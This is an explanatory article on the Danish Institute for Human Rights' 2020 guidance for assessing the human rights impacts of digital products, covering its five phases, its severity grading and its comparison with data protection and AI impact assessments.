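# The Danish Institute for Human Rights' Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities

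## Origins, basis in the UN Guiding Principles, and intended users

*Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (2020) is a manual for finding out how a digital product, service or project harms people's human rights and deciding what to do about it. Emil Lindblad Kernell and Cathrine Bloch Veiberg wrote it for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which published it on 23 November 2020, according to Kernell's *Danish Institute for Human Rights publishes guidance* (2020).

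The manual explains how to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of a single product, service or project, such as a bank's credit-scoring algorithm or a social media platform's entry into a new country. A team works through five phases, from planning to reporting, and consults the people whose rights are at stake ("rightsholders"). The term "digital activities" covers collecting and processing data, making automated decisions, moderating users' posts, hosting content and providing internet infrastructure. The guidance has no legal force of its own.

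### The institute and the making of the guidance

The institute is Denmark's national human rights institution, funded by the state but independent. Parliament founded it in 1987 as the Danish Centre for Human Rights, and it has had its present name since 2002, according to *Danish Institute for Human Rights*, a profile by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. For ten years it shared an institution with the Danish Institute for International Studies. An act in force since January 2013 made it separate again, according to its *Acts and bylaws* page.

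In Denmark, the Danish Institute for Human Rights advises parliament and government on new laws. The newspaper B.T.'s *Institut* (2026) reports that in December 2026 it urged parliament to add independent Danish monitoring to a bill on sending rejected asylum seekers to Rwanda. Abroad, where it has no monitoring mandate, the institute cooperates with ministries, police forces, civil society and companies, according to its *About us* page. The guidance is part of this cooperative work.

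The institute already had a general method for assessing business projects. Its toolbox, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2016) first issued in a trial version and revised in 2020, has five phases and ten criteria for a good assessment. Like other methods of its time, it grew out of environmental and social impact assessment for large projects with what Kernell and Veiberg call a physical footprint. Someone assessing a mine or a factory can mark the affected area on a map and talk to the people who live there, but the people affected by software may not live in any one area. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 1* (2020), the part of the guidance on planning, describes a platform built for one country that also attracts users in a neighbouring country with the same language, while the company has its headquarters elsewhere. A digital product can also harm people who never use it, for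 example when someone posts their personal details online and violence follows offline.

According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' project page, *Human rights impact assessment of digital activities*, the work was undertaken because companies inside and outside the technology sector had little guidance on assessing digital products. Kernell and Veiberg kept the toolbox's phases and criteria and adapted the questions and examples.

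Twenty expert reviewers discussed the subject at a workshop in Denmark in November 2019. The people Kernell and Veiberg thank for their input include staff of Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the telecommunications company Telia, as well as people from the UN human rights office and civil society groups such as ARTICLE 19, Global Partners Digital and Ranking Digital Rights. Researchers at the University of Essex helped with the comparison to data protection assessments. The institute funded the work from general operating funds it receives from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the acknowledgements list no corporate funder.

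The guidance also states that the reviewers' contributions do not amount to an endorsement. This caveat matters because the circle of people involved was small. The launch announcement, *New guide to help companies act responsibly, when acting digitally*, carries praise from Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital and Jan Rydzak of Ranking Digital Rights, both of whom had reviewed the text. The three company assessments that the guidance describes as examples concern Facebook, Telia and Google, each of which had an employee among the reviewers. The guidance adds that it does not vouch for the quality of these assessments. The early praise is therefore weak evidence that the method works, though these connections do not make the method itself worse.

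### The UN Guiding Principles and due diligence

The guidance bases its view of companies' human rights responsibilities on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie developed the principles while serving as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They rest on three pillars.

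The first pillar of the UN Guiding Principles is the duty of states to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. A state is not responsible for every abuse by a private firm, but it can breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The second pillar is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with any harm they are involved in. The third is access to remedy, which requires both states and companies to make it easier for victims to get harm put right, in or out of court.

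Most of the guidance concerns the responsibility of companies, which, unlike the duty of states, is not in itself an obligation under international law. The Principles apply to every business, whatever its size, sector or ownership, but they create no new international legal obligations. Companies are expected to meet their responsibility, but they are legally bound to do so only where another law requires it. Kernell and Veiberg call due diligence a "requirement" of the Principles in this sense. The UN commentary also gives national human rights institutions a role in guiding businesses, which the institute was fulfilling when it wrote the guidance.

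Human rights due diligence is an ongoing process across a whole business. The company identifies and assesses harm, prevents or mitigates it, tracks how well its measures work, and accounts for the results. It should draw on human rights expertise, consult the people it may affect, and pay particular attention to groups at heightened risk. It should assess risk to people, which often differs from risk to the business, and repeat the assessment regularly.

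The Principles do not require an HRIA as such. Kernell and Veiberg treat it as one tool among several, following *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights* (2020), a paper by the UN human rights office's technology project, OHCHR B-Tech. An HRIA touches on every step of due diligence, but only for one product or market at one point in time. A company might commission one before it launches an app in a particular country, but its due diligence should have begun earlier and should continue afterwards, both for that app and for everything else the company does.

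Kernell and Veiberg worry that impact assessments will displace the work they are meant to support. Managers may regard human rights as done once the report arrives, and staff may feel less responsible for risks if nobody brings the findings into the decisions staff make. Companies pushed to do assessments can even come to think that respecting rights means ticking boxes and meeting disclosure rules. To guard against this, Kernell and Veiberg want the company itself to write an action plan after the report and assign each action to someone.

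### Causing harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it

What a company has to do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or has operations, products or services directly linked to it through a business relationship. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 4* (2020), the part of the guidance on responses, gives required actions and an example for each kind of involvement.

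A bank causes harm if it scores loan applicants with an algorithm that indirectly discriminates against ethnic minorities, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule puts them at a disadvantage. The bank must end the harm, prevent it from recurring, and provide or help provide a remedy for the people already harmed. Kernell and Veiberg say the bank should stop using the system immediately, until it has fixed the problem. The bank has the same responsibilities if it bought the software from someone else. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 3* (2020), on the analysis of impacts, gives the example of a real estate company that causes discrimination when it buys a hiring algorithm that relies on the company's own past data and recommends only men from the ethnic majority.

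The seller of such software may also be involved. The guidance gives the example of a developer that contributes to harm by marketing an algorithm for "efficient hiring" without warning its customers, although it knows that the product could discriminate and intrude on privacy. A company in this position has to end its own contribution, provide or cooperate in a remedy, and use its leverage, which is its ability to change the conduct of whoever else is causing the harm. If it has too little leverage, it has to build more. The guidance suggests that the developer contact its customers, explain the risks and train them to avoid those risks. These steps may protect future applicants, but they do nothing for the people whom the software has already turned away, even though the general rule calls for a remedy.

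The Guidance illustrates direct linkage with a private equity fund that invests in a biotech company operating in a country without data protection laws. The fund does due diligence and recommends better data practices, but an outside audit later finds that the company has kept excessive data without its users' knowledge. The fund should use its position as an investor to demand that the company improve its practices and delete the surplus data. It does not have to provide a remedy, though it may take part in one. When choosing its response, a directly linked company should weigh how severe the situation is, how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is to the product, and whether ending it would itself harm people's rights.

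Whether a company owes anyone a remedy can therefore depend on whether it contributed to a harm or is only linked to it, and that line is hard to draw. Kernell and Veiberg describe the categories as a continuum. A company that knows it is linked to a harm and does nothing may come to contribute to it. What a company could have foreseen also matters. In one of their examples, a developer sells a tool for scraping social media, and the buyer uses it to supply a government that is watching its political opponents. The developer contributes to the harm because it should have been aware of the risk. In another, a developer sells body-language recognition to a law enforcement agency and wrongful arrests of minorities increase, but the developer counts only as linked. The guidance does not explain why, beyond mentioning that the agency bought the product off the shelf, and the risk looks at least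 as easy to foresee as in the first example. Kernell and Veiberg advise against letting arguments about classification delay action, which is sensible while the harm is going on but does not settle who owes a remedy afterwards.

The order in which a company addresses harms depends on their severity, meaning how many people they affect, how grave they are and how hard they are to undo. A company may therefore need to act on a very severe harm to which it is only linked before a milder one to which it contributes. Its responsibility under the Principles does not extend to addressing every abuse in its sector or value chain.

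### Who should use it, and what it leaves out

The primary users are the practitioners and consultants who carry out assessments, the company staff who commission and oversee them, and public bodies that buy and use digital systems, for example in health care or the courts. The companies may build or buy technology. The guidance's scenarios include a supermarket chain whose cameras gauge shoppers' interest in its products, a carmaker starting a car-sharing programme and a law firm with a chatbot for initial legal advice. Kernell and Veiberg expect the guidance to be most useful to companies that have already surveyed their overall human rights risks and know which areas need closer examination.

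The Guidance mostly addresses businesses and extends the same recommendations to public bodies, although the two differ in their legal obligations. In one scenario, a state entity commissions an algorithm to identify vulnerable groups for social security programmes. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a state keeps its human rights obligations when it hands a service to a private firm, and it should make its expectations clear in the contract and oversee the work. An assessment is therefore a way for that entity to meet its existing legal obligations.

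Other readers may use the guidance without running an assessment themselves. Investors and development banks can use it to ask about the risks of digital projects they fund. National human rights institutions can draw on it when they advise on impact assessment laws, as can government departments when they set standards for business. Civil society groups can use it to press a company for an assessment or to check one the company has already commissioned.

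The method leaves out some of the technology industry's largest effects. To keep it closely fitted to digital activities, Kernell and Veiberg exclude labour rights in the mineral and hardware supply chain, the climate effects of data centres, other effects of physical infrastructure, jobs lost to automation, and labour rights in the gig economy. They add in an endnote that companies are still expected to assess all of their impacts, including these, and that platforms' business models may severely affect gig workers.

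An HRIA under the guidance therefore examines only part of the harm for which a company may be responsible. The scope can also look odd to workers, because the guidance lists a warehouse that plans to track its staff with biometric devices as a scenario but excludes the labour rights of a delivery platform's couriers. An assessment can be broader. When the institute and two partners assessed Myanmar's whole communications sector in 2014 and 2015, they also talked to the day labourers who dug the trenches for fibre cable.

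### When to carry out an assessment

Because the Principles require no HRIA, each company has to decide when one is worth the effort. Kernell and Veiberg set no numerical threshold. They want severity to guide the choice, with threats to life and health first, and they suggest that companies draw up their own list of circumstances in which staff should carry out an HRIA or explain why they did not. Their own list of possible triggers includes:

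- entering or leaving a market where the authorities protect rights poorly, especially free expression and privacy;
- designing, launching or using a new and untested product;
- a major change to a product or a business model, such as a move from subscriptions to targeted advertising;
- a political or legal change, such as a law that lets police demand user data without a warrant;
- evidence that people use a product in unforeseen and harmful ways, as when political groups take up video software meant for commercials to distort their opponents' messages;
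- acquiring or partnering with a company to which any of this applies.

Changes on the list can be good ones. The Guidance gives the introduction of end-to-end encryption on a messaging service as an example of a major product shift, and most people would count that as a gain for privacy.

Once a company sees the need for a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), it should start early in the project cycle or product development, and revisit the findings when the product, market, law or politics changes. Revisiting them need not involve a second HRIA. The published assessments that the Guidance describes took place at very different stages. Google commissioned one to inform the development of a tool that recognises celebrities in video. The 2018 assessment of Facebook in Sri Lanka examined a platform already operating there. Telia commissioned its assessments in Eurasia after announcing that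 it would sell its subsidiaries in the region, and each took about two months.

Early in development, the team knows least about what it has to assess. Kernell and Veiberg explain that to plan an HRIA, the team needs to know what the product is, where people will use it and for what. For example, synthetic speech for people with speaking impairments may also appeal to advertising agencies, and the two uses put different people at risk. In an endnote to their list of triggers for an HRIA, Kernell and Veiberg concede that a robust one may not be feasible in early development, while the uses are unclear, or during a merger or acquisition, because the company then has difficulty consulting anyone outside. The triggers include new and untested products and acquisitions, so they doubt that a company can do an HRIA properly on two of the occasions they list for doing one.

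The Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities states that due diligence should continue even when a product's uses are unclear, and that a company must never treat this difficulty as permission to ignore the harm. This suggests lighter internal work early in development, and a full human rights impact assessment once the team can name the likely uses and places but can still change the design. The Guidance does not specify when that point comes, though, so a company that would rather not consult outsiders could keep describing its product's uses as unclear until the launch.

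## The five phases of an assessment

The phases of an HRIA overlap. Interviews in the second phase can reveal a harm that nobody foresaw in the first, so the plan has to leave room for new topics.

### Phase 1: planning and scoping

The team begins with the company's account of its product and with desk research. It records the product's likely uses and markets, how the product makes money, and its stage of development. It also studies which rights the country's law protects, whether the courts enforce them, and whether the country has a history of internet shutdowns or sectarian violence. National averages can mislead. In 2019 urban Delhi had 171 internet subscribers per 100 people, because many people hold several subscriptions, while rural Jammu and Kashmir had 17.

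Scoping also covers indirect effects, which Kernell and Veiberg call second- and third-order impacts. When a platform removes a journalist's posts, for example, it restricts the journalist's freedom of expression, and readers may then lose information they need to take part in public life or protect their health.

A team working only from headquarters could miss harms that are visible only to people who know the place. One example comes from a study that was not an HRIA. In 2019 a law clinic at the University of Connecticut interviewed 15 human rights defenders in Guatemala and analysed social media accounts there. It found that attackers called defenders "terrorists", which Facebook's rules allowed. In Guatemala the word recalls the state's genocidal campaign against indigenous peoples in the 1980s, so calling an indigenous defender a terrorist is an ethnic attack.

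Phase 1 produces the terms of reference, a document that sets out the purpose, scope, methods, timetable and budget, the roles of the company and the team, and what the company will publish. The terms should name international human rights standards as the benchmark and provide for an action plan. For a large project, the company can commission the scoping separately and write the terms afterwards. It can then estimate the cost better, ask rightsholders for their views, and still decide to use the money differently.

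The guidance says the team should always be independent of the company. Employees may join for parts of the work or sit on a steering group, but outsiders should talk to rightsholders, analyse the findings and write the report. An in-house team would find it harder to win people's trust or to recommend something expensive, such as hiring more human rights staff. The team needs expertise in human rights and in the technology, along with local members who speak the language. Its independence is limited, however, because a company that commissions an HRIA also chooses the team and sets its budget.

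### Phase 2: data collection and context analysis

The issues identified during scoping determine what evidence the team looks for. The team conducts interviews, focus groups and surveys, and also draws on statistics, expert reports and the company's own records. It uses this evidence to write a context analysis, which describes how far people in a given place enjoy their rights at a given time. The analysis helps the team predict harm and, after a launch, can also help it establish what harm has happened.

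*Phase 2* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) measures the existing situation against international human rights standards. Environmental assessments use the equivalent study, called a baseline, as a neutral point of comparison. *Phase 2* rejects that use because it would let a product pass as long as it made nothing worse, so that a surveillance tool could be wrongly accepted just because the state already spied on its critics.

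Every source of data has gaps. A loan applicant can describe being refused but may be unable to tell that an algorithm discriminated. The company knows which posts it removed and whom its advertisers targeted but may not share this data, so the team should list any data that the company did not make available. The team also has to break its data down by group, because overall figures can hide a pattern. For example, very few people may complain about a credit-scoring system, yet nearly all the complaints may come from one ethnic minority. The team must let participants decide whether to disclose their ethnicity or sexual orientation, so the breakdown may be incomplete.

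The team also chooses indicators, which it can reuse later to check whether the company's measures work. Structural indicators concern commitments, such as a human rights policy. Process indicators concern effort, such as a procedure for handling requests for user data. Outcome indicators concern results, such as the rise in discrimination complaints after a public authority automated its decisions. Numbers alone are only a warning sign. For example, a company may count everyone as having access to its complaints system, but the team may learn from interviews that people on low incomes cannot spare the time to use it.

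### Consultation throughout the assessment

Most interviews take place in phase 2, but consultation starts during scoping and continues through the evaluation. *Cross-Cutting*, the part of the guidance on stakeholder engagement, describes consultation as a precondition for assessing human rights impacts (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020). The team has to explain the product in terms people understand and translate their concerns into the language of rights.

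If a company consults only its users, it can miss the people it harms most. For example, someone who has never opened an account on a platform may appear in a video that others upload. The user of a decision-making algorithm is the bank or agency that runs it, but the rightsholders are the people whose applications it assesses. The team therefore maps everyone involved by how much they influence the product and how much it affects them, and pays most attention to people who are heavily affected but have little influence.

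Including non-users makes consultation even more difficult. *Phase 5* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) gives three reasons why consultation is already harder for digital products: there may be billions of people to consult, one product may have many uses, and the people it affects may live all over the world. Companies should still try to consult them directly. The guidance calls for an "appropriate amount" of rightsholders from each group but doesn't explain how to determine that number.

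Proxies can stand in when direct contact with affected people is impossible or inappropriate. A product may be too early in development for anyone to identify the people it will affect. In a repressive country, an interview may put someone in danger. Stigma, or distrust of the company, may also keep people from talking. The proxy may be a local or international organisation, an academic, or a relative or carer of someone who cannot describe their own experience.

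The team should check how well a proxy knows the group it speaks for. An LGBTI organisation whose members are almost all young gay men cannot speak for everyone it claims to represent, and a researcher who has done only one short project may know only part of a community's experience. A relative may see harm in a product that the person concerned values, so the team should ask whether that person can take part with support. Much of the testimony before a launch may come from proxies, in which case the quality of the whole assessment depends on these checks.

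Most meetings with rightsholders should take place without company staff. Kernell and Veiberg warn that even arriving in a company car, or using the company's video software, can make people wary. But employees who hear a complaint in person may be more willing to act on it, and their presence at the start can reassure people who are tired of consultations. Online meetings reach more places and can be encrypted, but they suit established advocacy groups better than people with poor internet connections or little trust in the company.

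### Phase 3: analysing impacts

The team now uses its evidence to list harms in order of priority. A harm counts as a human rights impact if an act or omission reduces someone's ability to enjoy a right. People's perceptions matter but are not enough to establish whether there is an impact. A user may believe that a platform is suppressing a post that was simply unpopular. Another may feel safe because the platform promises to anonymise data, although flaws in its method let outsiders re-identify people.

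One impact can lead to others. A health insurer that buys a customer's fitness tracker data without their agreement intrudes on their privacy. If it then raises their premium or refuses cover, it may also affect their right to health. The guidance calls privacy a "gateway" right for this reason.

For untested products, the guidance suggests supplementing the HRIA with futures thinking, an exercise from the consultancy BSR. The team picks a plausible development, works out its first consequences and the consequences of those, checks them all against a list of human rights, and looks for ways to prevent any harm. If driverless cars became universal, for example, a car might lock in a passenger it identified as wanted and call the police, creating a risk of arbitrary arrest.

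#### Grading severity

The team judges each impact by its scope, scale and irremediability. Kernell and Veiberg offer the following grades as one way to do so.

| Grade | Scope: how many people | Scale: how grave | Irremediability: how hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than 20% of the population in the affected area, or more than 50% of an identifiable group | May cause death, or damage to health that could significantly reduce quality or length of life | Difficult: remedy is hard or impossible, nothing can replace the loss, the group largely rejects the remedy, or the business partner has little capacity to provide it |
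| B | More than 10% of the population, or 10–50% of a group | Infringes access to basic necessities such as education or a livelihood, damages something the group or experts value highly, or affects priority public services | Moderate: remedy is possible but not easy, the group accepts it, and the partner can provide it with some support |
| C | More than 5% of the population, or less than 10% of a group | All other impacts | Easy: remedy is simple, the group accepts it, and the partner can provide it |

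The group percentages keep a harm to a minority from being overlooked because it affects a small share of all users. In the guidance's example, a communication platform harms only 0.1% of its users, but these people make up 25% of a religious minority. If the platform has 10 million users, the harm affects 10,000 people in a minority of 40,000. The 0.1% is far below the 5% needed even for a C, but 25% of the minority is enough for a B, and Kernell and Veiberg consider this second figure more relevant.

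The grade depends on how the team defines the group. If 9,000 of those 10,000 people were women, and the minority included 15,000 women, the harm would affect 60% of the minority's women and the scope would be an A. Under the guidance, the choice of groups depends on the context. Percentages also work poorly for the largest platforms, since measuring against the population of an area makes more sense for a mine than for a global service. If a platform with two billion users harmed 80 million of them, spread evenly across every group, the share would be 4% and the scope would be a C.

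Who is affected can matter as much as how many. Three harms might each affect five people in every hundred, but if the same five women human rights defenders suffer all three, the team may have found persecution. Vulnerability also counts under scale, since a biased credit decision hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one who can afford to appeal.

The guidance applies the grades to an algorithm that helps judges decide sentences by estimating whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. Defendants cannot appeal the algorithm's estimate.

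- **Scope: B.** The total number of people may be small, but most of them are indigenous and belong to a vulnerable group.
- **Scale: A.** The algorithm affects everyone's right to a fair trial, and its effect on indigenous defendants is also discriminatory.
- **Irremediability: B.** A court can change a sentence but cannot give back years of family life or undo all the damage to someone's health and job prospects.

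Kernell and Veiberg conclude that, overall, this "might be considered" an impact of "high severity". The example does not follow the table closely. It gives no percentage to support the B for scope, and the table's definition of an A for scale refers to death and damage to health, not unfair trials. They evidently rely on their judgement of the case as well as on the thresholds.

The guidance also gives no rule for combining the letters. One high grade can be enough to make an impact severe, but the guidance does not specify whether A, C, C should come before B, B, B. It sets no universal threshold either, because severity is relative to the other impacts in the same assessment. The team has to rely on professional judgement and dialogue with rightsholders or their proxies.

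Avoiding a formula makes sense because averaging the grades could push a deadly harm down the list if it affected only a few people. But without a formula, two competent teams could rank the same harms differently, and a reader could not tell from the letter grades which team was right. The reasons a team writes beside each grade therefore matter more than the grade. The company has to address all the harms, so the ranking decides only which ones it addresses first.

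#### Likelihood, benefits and cumulative impacts

The team considers severity before likelihood. Under *Guiding Principle 24*, the company should first address the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable, unless the law gives it specific guidance. The team asks which impacts are most likely only if there are too many severe potential impacts to handle together. It then considers whether users have the motive and skill to misuse the product, whether the product's developers understand human rights well enough to design out the risk, and whether local law makes the harm more probable.

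Ordinary risk scoring often multiplies probability by damage, which can rank an unlikely death below a frequent nuisance. Ranking harms by severity first prevents this. But a remote, terrible scenario can then draw resources away from a milder harm that is almost certain, and the guidance sets no minimum probability for taking a scenario seriously.

Benefits cannot cancel out harms. A surveillance company might call its technology a net benefit because violent crime has fallen, even though its use by police has led to more wrongful arrests of people from ethnic minorities. Those people still have a claim against those responsible, even if other residents are safer. Kernell and Veiberg therefore want companies to report good works separately. An HRIA can cover charitable projects, but the team should look mainly for harm. For example, free learning software for poor schoolchildren might collect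 data for advertisers.

Cumulative impacts arise when several products or activities affect the same people. Being refused credit once may be a minor setback, but if connected systems share the refusal, the applicant may also be denied insurance and then, without insurance, a job. Impacts can also accumulate through repetition. A moderator may lean towards free expression when considering one borderline post, but thousands of such posts in a conflict area may call for protecting people's safety.

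Companies easily overlook cumulative impacts because each company contributes only a little and may act within accepted limits. The victims, often people with few resources, have to seek a response from many companies at once. The guidance calls for every HRIA to cover cumulative impacts and for its findings to be shared with other companies, since one company can rarely solve the problem alone. The grading table has no separate place for cumulative impacts, so the team has to decide whether to grade its client's small share or the combined harm.

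### Phase 4: prevention, mitigation and remedy

In phase 4, the company, the team and the people consulted use the ranked list to draw up an impact management plan together. The person responsible for each measure needs the time, skills and money to carry it out.

The plan follows an order common to many kinds of impact assessment, which is to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them where nothing else works. A search engine company worried about police demands for its users' data can avoid some of the harm by collecting less. It can reduce the rest by checking the legal basis of every request and interpreting each one narrowly. Kernell and Veiberg add that the measures must themselves respect human rights and that compensation should not be the default remedy. They also say that a company cannot offset harm in one place with good done elsewhere,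 as environmental schemes sometimes allow.

The company can use its leverage over another party by writing human rights standards into contracts or selling a risky product only to approved customers. Some problems require companies to act together. For example, all the telecommunications operators in a country may have some joint influence over government internet shutdowns, which a single operator can do little about.

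Monitoring shows whether the measures work and may reveal harms the team missed. The plan should specify what to monitor, how often, who will do it and how to follow up. A company might check an algorithm's output for bias, look out for unintended uses and count complaints from vulnerable groups. Severe findings should go to senior management immediately. Outsiders may doubt the results if the company pays for the monitoring, so the guidance suggests that an independent panel administer the money. It also recommends involving rightsholders in monitoring, but says that the methods come mainly from projects such as mines and need more discussion to adapt them to digital products.

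People also need a way to complain, both about the product and about the HRIA itself. If the company has no complaint channel, Kernell and Veiberg want it to open a preliminary one at the start of the assessment. A permanent channel may have to serve many countries and languages, and it must be open to people who don't use the product. There is little evidence on whether company complaint channels work, and most of it comes from other industries.

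### Phase 5: reporting and evaluation

The final report should state who wrote it, who paid for it, which methods the team used and what limitations those methods had. It should explain the product in words a layperson can understand. For each impact, it should give the context, the severity, the proposed measures, a timeline and the person responsible. Kernell and Veiberg suggest agreeing at the start that the company may correct factual errors and propose improvements while the team keeps editorial control.

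The guidance treats publication as an integral part of a good HRIA. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies whose operations pose risks of severe impacts should report formally on how they address them. Some laws, such as France's Duty of Vigilance Law, require companies to report on their due diligence. The guidance describes publishing an HRIA as in the spirit of such laws, but does not say that they require it.

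A company may withhold the full report if disclosure could be harmful. The clearest case is a risk of retaliation against people who took part, which the team should consider even if those people consented to publication. The guidance also allows withholding when disclosure might hinder the company's work on human rights with a government or business partner. This exception is much easier to abuse, because nearly any embarrassing finding could strain such a relationship. The guidance asks for "defensible justifications" for leaving information out but provides no outside body to judge them.

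In the meantime, the company can publish a summary or combined data from several countries, or present the findings at meetings. Kernell and Veiberg see these as temporary steps towards full disclosure. Rightsholders, investors and regulators may still receive information that the public version omits. People who took part should hear the main findings in a language and form they can use, and have a chance to comment on the proposed measures.

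Evaluation has two stages. The team first asks whether the HRIA met its objectives. After publication, a review examines whether the company carried out its measures, whether the people affected think those measures worked, and whether new harms have appeared. The assessment team has usually left by then, so the terms of reference should provide for follow-up, which may range from occasional calls to a new assessment one or two years later.

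## Comparison with other impact assessments

A company with a risky digital product may already have to assess it under data protection or AI law. To show what an HRIA would add, Kernell and Veiberg set out ten criteria for a good HRIA and compare it with three other kinds of assessment.

### The ten criteria

Five criteria concern the process:

- participation: affected people or their representatives take part at every stage, including the design of the assessment;
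- non-discrimination: consultation reaches people whom it might otherwise miss, for example through women-only meetings or help with transport;
- empowerment: people get enough time and explanation to take part, and independent legal or technical advice if they need it;
- transparency: participants learn enough about the product to judge its effects, and the company publishes as much as it safely can;
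- accountability: the team has human rights expertise, and named people have the resources to carry out each measure.

The other five concern the content:

- benchmark: the team applies international human rights standards and explains why it leaves out any right;
- scope: the team covers harm that the company causes, contributes to or is linked to, as well as cumulative harm and the legacy of earlier projects, such as a minority's distrust of digital health services after one discriminated against it;
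- severity: the team judges harm by its consequences for people and takes their views into account;
- mitigation: the company addresses every impact, starting with the most severe if it has to choose;
- access to remedy: people can complain about the product and the HRIA, and the company's complaint channel does not keep them out of court.

The criteria come mainly from writing about HRIAs, which helps explain why an HRIA meets them better than other assessments do. They also leave out enforcement, so a company could meet all ten without any public authority checking its work.

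### Data protection, ethical and technology assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and explains how it will address them. If it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it must consult the data protection authority. Organisations that do not comply can be fined.

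Kernell and Veiberg find the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) narrower than a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). A DPIA covers only data processing, and the rights it considers come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not include every internationally recognised right. The organisation has to seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and it does not have to publish the results. Unlike an HRIA, a DPIA does not include planning remedies for people already harmed.

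In practice, DPIAs may be even narrower. The law professor Mantelero (2024) observes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that they address rights other than data protection only minimally. For example, a bank could thoroughly check the security of its credit-scoring data but barely examine whether the scores are discriminatory.

Kernell and Veiberg think human rights impact assessments and data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) could borrow from each other. An organisation doing a DPIA could publish its findings, look for cumulative harm and consult proxies when it cannot reach affected people, instead of dropping consultation as unfeasible. The GDPR has supervisory authorities, which the UN Guiding Principles lack. If the two methods merged, either data protection authorities would need more human rights expertise or national human rights institutions would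 need wider mandates and more money. The Danish institute is one of these institutions, so it has an interest in which option is chosen.

An ethical impact assessment examines whether a project serves the common good. Its steps resemble those of an HRIA, but the organisation chooses its own ethical standards, and in the most minimal version only the project's managers take part. Kernell and Veiberg warn that a company could pick whichever approach suits it financially and use the result for "ethics washing". Companies seldom publish these assessments, so outsiders can rarely check them. Mantelero similarly argues that general ethical principles have left the AI industry much freedom to adapt them to its business interests. But Kernell and Veiberg see ethics as a useful way to start a conversation about human rights in a company that already discusses its technology in ethical terms.

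Unlike a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), technology assessment is meant to inform public and political debate about a technology such as facial recognition. Governments, regional bodies and companies all carry it out, and they study benefits as well as harms. It tends to continue over time, whereas an HRIA covers one point in time. Outside the health sector, however, it has no agreed international standard for judging a technology, so affected people have less basis for holding a company to account.

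### Separate, combined or sector-wide

A company could add human rights questions to one of these assessments instead of carrying out a separate HRIA. Kernell and Veiberg say the choice should depend on context. A combined assessment costs less, uses procedures that staff already know and spares people repeated consultations. It also lets a company examine human rights without using the term, which can help in countries where the subject is politically sensitive.

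When a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is combined with another assessment, rights can get lost among the other topics, and the assessors may know little about human rights. The combined assessment may also be less transparent, since the law often does not require companies to publish mandatory assessments such as data protection impact assessments. A separate HRIA gives more attention to rights and to vulnerable groups, though managers may find its recommendations harder to fit into existing systems and feel less committed to them.

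Which of these considerations matters most will vary, and the guidance contains no test for deciding, though the ten criteria could serve as one. A combined assessment that left out affected people or whole categories of rights would achieve its savings by giving up what makes an HRIA useful.

Kernell and Veiberg suggest assessing a whole sector when many of its companies face the same problems. The Myanmar study did this as the country opened its telecommunications market and the share of people with mobile phones rose from 7% in 2012 to 33% in 2014. The researchers examined companies' conduct and the government's laws, which an HRIA of one operator would be less likely to cover in depth. They also made the first map of the industry and offered it to companies in return for taking part. Few companies had heard of human rights, so the researchers asked them what they did and why, and drew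 their own conclusions about rights.

### Three frameworks for AI and automated decisions

Kernell and Veiberg also name algorithmic impact assessment but do not compare it with an HRIA. Canada has required algorithmic impact assessments for automated decisions by its federal government since 2019. Two European frameworks for AI are newer: HUDERIA, a voluntary method from the Council of Europe, and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires of some organisations that use high-risk AI.

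| | HRIA under the guidance | DPIA | Canada's assessment | HUDERIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Nobody | Organisations in charge of processing personal data | Most federal institutions | Nobody | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Trigger | The company's judgement, guided by severity | Processing likely to create a high risk | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | The user's choice | Planned use of a high-risk AI system, except in critical infrastructure |
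| Which rights count | All internationally recognised human rights | Rights in the EU Charter | Rights and freedoms, alongside health, economic and environmental effects | Human rights, plus democracy and the rule of law | EU fundamental rights |
| Consulting affected people | Essential, through proxies if necessary | Where appropriate | Earns points | Optional | Optional |
| Grading risk | Severity first, then likelihood; no formula | The organisation chooses a method | Points, converted into four levels | Severity and probability; the user chooses how to combine them | Severity and probability; no set scale |
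| Publication | Expected, with exceptions | Not required | Required | Encouraged | Article 27 requires notice to an authority, not publication |
| Enforcement | None | Data protection authorities, with fines | Treasury Board | None | National authorities; each country sets penalties |

An EU bank that scores loan applicants with AI would probably need both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment. It could meet the legal requirements for both without speaking to any applicants.

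#### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it when they begin designing a system and again before they put it into use, and they publish the final results. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among its users.

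The answers about risk can add up to 169 points, and the answers about mitigation to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. The result, as a percentage, places the project in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact.

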